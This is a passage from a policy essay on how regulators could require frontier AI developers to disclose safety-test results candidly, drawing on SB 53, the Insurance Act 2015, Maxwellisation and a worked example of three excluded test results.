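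A narrow duty is easier to obey because a company knows whether it is lying and can work through a list, but it can't be sure what an official will later consider material. Kornblith's complaint in the North Anna case, that the reporting requirements kept changing, would be stronger in AI, where researchers still disagree about which tests matter. Clear rules are also easier to enforce, as *Safavian* showed.

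These are good reasons to list some items that every developer must disclose, but they don't justify requiring only those items. A list can cover only the dangers its drafters have thought of, and companies will lobby to shorten it. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That leaves out near misses, which are often the most useful warnings.

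A rule that bans only knowing falsehoods also favours a company whose licensing team never talks to its engineers, because the team can make false statements without knowing they are false. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether "intentionally" applies to misleading statements as well as false ones. If it does, the framework would not cover a careless half-truth.

The right to cure could weaken the rule further. A developer loses little by hiding a result if it has a month to put things right after someone catches it. The American nuclear regulator's practice of giving credit for early correction is a much better incentive.

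### Relying on the regulator's own tests

A duty of candour works only if someone can discover a breach. A regulator that ran its own tests on the model would depend much less on the developer's honesty, and the developer would gain less by choosing which results to report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's warning that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that without a firm requirement for outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This prediction is consistent with how the Carter Page errors came to light, after investigators gained access to the FBI's files.

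Independent testing can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model shows a dangerous capability in 3 of every 40 attempts, and the attempts are statistically independent. A regulator that made ten attempts would miss the capability 46 per cent of the time (0.925¹⁰). It would need 39 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. From the developer's records, the regulator could learn where to look and why the developer had abandoned a test, which testing the finished model would not reveal.

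Regulators that depend on developers for access and expertise may also start to see things as developers do. The field is small, and people move between developers and the bodies that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with twelve co-authors, discloses several such moves. One co-author now works for the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report's conclusions, but a regulator should still have someone outside its testing team, who doesn't need the developer's goodwill, read the same evidence.

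*Trust but Verify* treats disclosure and government verification as parts of one system, which seems right. A regulator could repeat a few tests chosen at random from the developer's list. If the developer could not predict which tests would be repeated, it would have good reason to report them all accurately.

### A draft rule

A rule that combines broad disclosure with independent checks could contain the following provisions.

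1. The rule covers every safety case that a regulator uses to decide whether a developer may train, use or release a model. Legislators must choose whether it also binds outside evaluators and contractors who supply evidence.
2. Before submitting the case, the developer must make a proper inquiry. It must ask everyone who tested the model for evidence against its claims, and send unexpected results to someone qualified to judge them. The regulator could set minimum tests in advance, judge afterwards whether the inquiry was reasonable, or do both.
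3. The developer must list every test and the number of attempts, including any it abandoned or excluded. It must give the reason for each exclusion and the date it recorded that reason.
4. A senior officer must sign a statement, no longer than five pages, of the strongest evidence against the safety case. The developer may reply in a separate document. Legislators could let employees who disagree attach their own statements.
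5. The developer must correct a material error or omission within two working days if it could affect safety, and within fifteen otherwise. The deadline could run from the day any employee has the information, or from the day someone qualified recognises its importance.
6. The regulator must appoint a challenger, who has access to the developer's records and staff and writes the case against approval. The challenger could be a separate team of officials or a group of outside experts, paid for by a levy on all developers.
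7. Evaluators may read and answer any passage about their work. Employees, former employees and contractors may send evidence to the regulator in confidence, and no contract may prevent them.
8. The developer has one opportunity to correct factual errors in the regulator's draft decision, and the regulator logs every change.
9. Each approval expires after six or twelve months. The developer must justify any renewal from the beginning.

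The five-page limit on the contrary statement makes the developer rank its problems. If a worse result emerges later, the regulator can ask why the statement left it out. The officer also can't responsibly sign without questioning the engineers, which should help stop the licensing team from working in ignorance.

It is harder to decide whether the time limit for corrections should start when any employee first sees a result or only when a qualified person does. A junior engineer may honestly mistake a real result for a glitch, but a company could also delay by keeping results from qualified people. It is probably better to start the time limit when the first employee sees the result, but reduce the penalty, perhaps to nothing, if the company had a sound system for passing results on and used it.

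The challenger should begin work before reading the developer's argument in detail. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that reviewers do their own analysis of how the system could cause severe harm and then compare it with the developer's. When they checked the logic of the case, two of them each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. A challenger could easily use both methods. Someone whose job is to object may object to everything, so the regulator should require the challenger to rank the objections and explain what evidence would settle each one.

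### Maxwellisation: letting the developer check the draft

British inquiries have long shown people the criticism they face before publishing it, a practice called Maxwellisation after litigation in the early 1970s involving the businessman Robert Maxwell. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Maxwellisation review and guidelines published* (2016), the courts held that inquiries must give a person a fair opportunity to respond to criticism before publication, but need not give a second. Cautious inquiry chairs usually offer a second opportunity anyway.

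The practice contributed to a 14-month delay in the official report on the failure of the bank HBOS. Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics* reports that 35 people and their lawyers had made 1,425 representations by July 2015, and that a member of the review team analysed each one. Parliament's Treasury Committee then commissioned two barristers, Andrew Green and Fraser Campbell, to review the practice.

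Green discussed their findings in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He thought the HBOS process had probably gone wrong much earlier, because the regulators seemed to have shown witnesses few of the underlying documents while gathering evidence. The witnesses could not answer the criticisms properly until they saw the draft, and the regulators then had to release 71 documents. Of the ten financial reports he examined, only the HBOS report was disproportionately delayed. Ten of the twelve authors who had used the process found it generally helpful, for instance for correcting factual errors.

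Critics also feared that lawyers would use the process to weaken an inquiry's conclusions. Green had seen little evidence of this, but he relied largely on the people who wrote the reports, and they might not notice or admit that they had softened a finding.

The review advised inquiry chairs to set the shortest fair deadline, which Green said would rarely need to exceed 21 days. Chairs should normally allow one round of comments, consider a template and a word limit, and refuse to negotiate their conclusions.

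Inquiries set up under the Inquiries Act have less freedom because their rules require them to send a warning letter to anyone they intend to criticise explicitly or significantly. Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into failures at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, said this added at least six months. JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* recommends making the letter optional.

Ireton explains why experienced people disagree about these letters. An inquiry that interviews witnesses has usually put the criticism to them already, but one that asks for written statements often has not. The second kind may receive some of its best information when people learn what it plans to say about them. She would therefore let each chair decide. In the UK *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), ministers said they could not commit to changing the legislation or the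 rules at that time.

A regulator reviewing a safety case resembles an inquiry that asks for written statements, because the developer writes the case before it knows the regulator's objections. The regulator should therefore put its main objections, with the relevant evidence, to the developer as questions during the review. The final check can then be short. The developer might have ten working days to complete a form identifying each incorrect sentence, what is wrong with it and the evidence for the correction. The developer would have to include errors in its own favour, and the regulator would ignore comments on its conclusions.

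It should send the draft to the challenger at the same time, and the relevant passages to any evaluators the draft mentions. Maxwellisation protects people whom a report criticises, so nobody receives a warning letter if a finding is too generous to the developer.

The log of changes departs from Green and Campbell's guidelines, which say chairs should generally not tell people whether their comments changed the draft. Withholding that information probably discourages bargaining, but a regulator can keep a log without showing it to the developer. The log would record each request, the regulator's response and the reason, and the challenger and any later reviewer could read it. If "the safeguards failed" became "the safeguards were not fully effective", they could see who had asked for the change.

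### Penal discharge and the Insurance Act 2015

English insurance law once had a penalty as severe as penal discharge. A business buying insurance must present the risk fairly, because it usually knows much more about it than the insurer does. Mishcon de Reya's *The Insurance Act 2015 10 years on what have we learned* explains that under the old law, an insurer could respond to a breach by avoiding the whole policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed.

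The *Insurance Act 2015* replaced this with graded remedies. The insurer has a remedy only if it shows that, without the breach, it would have refused the policy or offered different terms. If the breach was also deliberate or reckless, the insurer may avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premiums. A business is reckless if it did not care whether it was in breach. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* says that the insurer must prove the breach was deliberate or reckless.

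For other breaches, including innocent ones, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done without the breach. For example, if it would have charged £10,000 instead of £8,000, it can pay only 80 per cent of each claim.

Graded penalties would help an AI regulator too. Cancelling an approval would hurt hospitals and businesses that already used the model, so a regulator with no lesser penalty might hesitate to act at all. But the Act requires proof that the breach changed the insurer's decision, even when the business hid a fact on purpose. Penal discharge avoids this weakness. An insurer may be able to prove the change from its price lists, but an AI regulator has nothing comparable.

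A rule for AI should therefore keep the grades but drop this condition for deliberate or reckless breaches. In those cases, the regulator would fine the developer and normally suspend the approval, whether or not the missing result would have changed its decision. Like an English judge, it could keep the approval in force if suspending it would cause greater injustice. If the developer had been careless, the regulator would decide again on the full evidence and impose a smaller fine. After an honest mistake that the developer corrected in time, the regulator would decide again but impose no fine.

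The Act also lets a business correct its statements before the insurance contract begins, and a developer should be free to do the same before the regulator decides. Legislators would still have to choose who must prove recklessness. A regulator may struggle to prove what happened inside a company, so it seems reasonable to make the developer explain why a result was missing from a list it had certified as complete.

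### Forty attempts and three missing results

Suppose a developer makes 40 attempts to elicit a dangerous capability from its model, and three cross the regulator's threshold. The engineers examine those three, decide that software errors caused the results, and leave them out. The safety case reports 37 attempts, none of which crossed the threshold.

The engineers may be right, but they checked only the three results they did not want. Software errors could also have made some of the other 37 attempts fail, so a fair check would cover all 40. If the three results were real, the danger is considerable, because a user who made 40 independent attempts at the same success rate would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

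An English judge would expect the developer to report the three results, explain why it thought they were errors, and give a sceptic's likely reply. If it left out the results, it would risk losing its order even if its explanation later proved correct. Under the American nuclear rule, the safety case would also be incomplete without the results, because a reasonable official should consider them, and honest belief is no defence. The developer could include its engineers' sincere and properly researched opinion that the results were errors, but only alongside the results themselves.

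The surveillance court would want the results if they were anywhere in the FBI's files. Under the 2024 Act, the official swearing to the application would have to include them if aware of them. A Woods file would not reveal the omission, because every sentence about the other 37 attempts would have a supporting record.

A patent applicant would have to submit the results if someone covered by Rule 56 knew that they contradicted the applicant's argument. But an applicant that left them out would probably keep its patent, because a challenger would generally have to prove that the Office would have refused a claim if it had seen the results and that someone meant to deceive the Office.

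In the European Union, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report all the relevant results and supply at least five random samples from the test. Five samples drawn from all 40 attempts would include at least one of the three missing attempts only about a third of the time, and samples drawn from the other 37 would include none of them. The Commission could fine the developer for negligence, though it might first have to request the information formally.

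California's Attorney General could argue that the published report was misleading. The developer's defence would depend on whether it had acted reasonably and in good faith, so a written investigation of the software errors would help it far more than an engineer's quick guess. New York's similar law would probably raise the same question from 2027. An auditor in Illinois would need the original test logs to notice the gap. Under Anthropic's proposal, even a developer that had broken the rule would apparently have 30 days to correct its report.

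American aviation law would require disclosure of the equivalent results only if they fell within its list, and would punish only a knowing omission. METR's questions might have uncovered the results, especially if an engineer had read the company's answers, but the company would have faced no legal penalty. No British law requires the developer to mention them to the AI Security Institute. The terms of the American federal assessment are secret, but a developer that knowingly told federal assessors it had made only 37 attempts could be committing a crime.

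Under the draft rule, the developer would list all 40 attempts and explain why it excluded three. Those three would probably come first in the signed statement of contrary evidence. The challenger could read the logs and ask the developer to fix the errors and repeat all 40 attempts. If none crossed the threshold, the regulator could accept the developer's reasons for the exclusions, and the developer might have lost only a few days. If some did, the regulator would know before release.

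If the developer left the three results off its list and an employee reported them after approval, the regulator would first find out why they were missing. If the omission was deliberate or reckless, the regulator would normally withdraw its approval and fine the developer, even if the results really were software errors, because the developer had no right to decide that alone.
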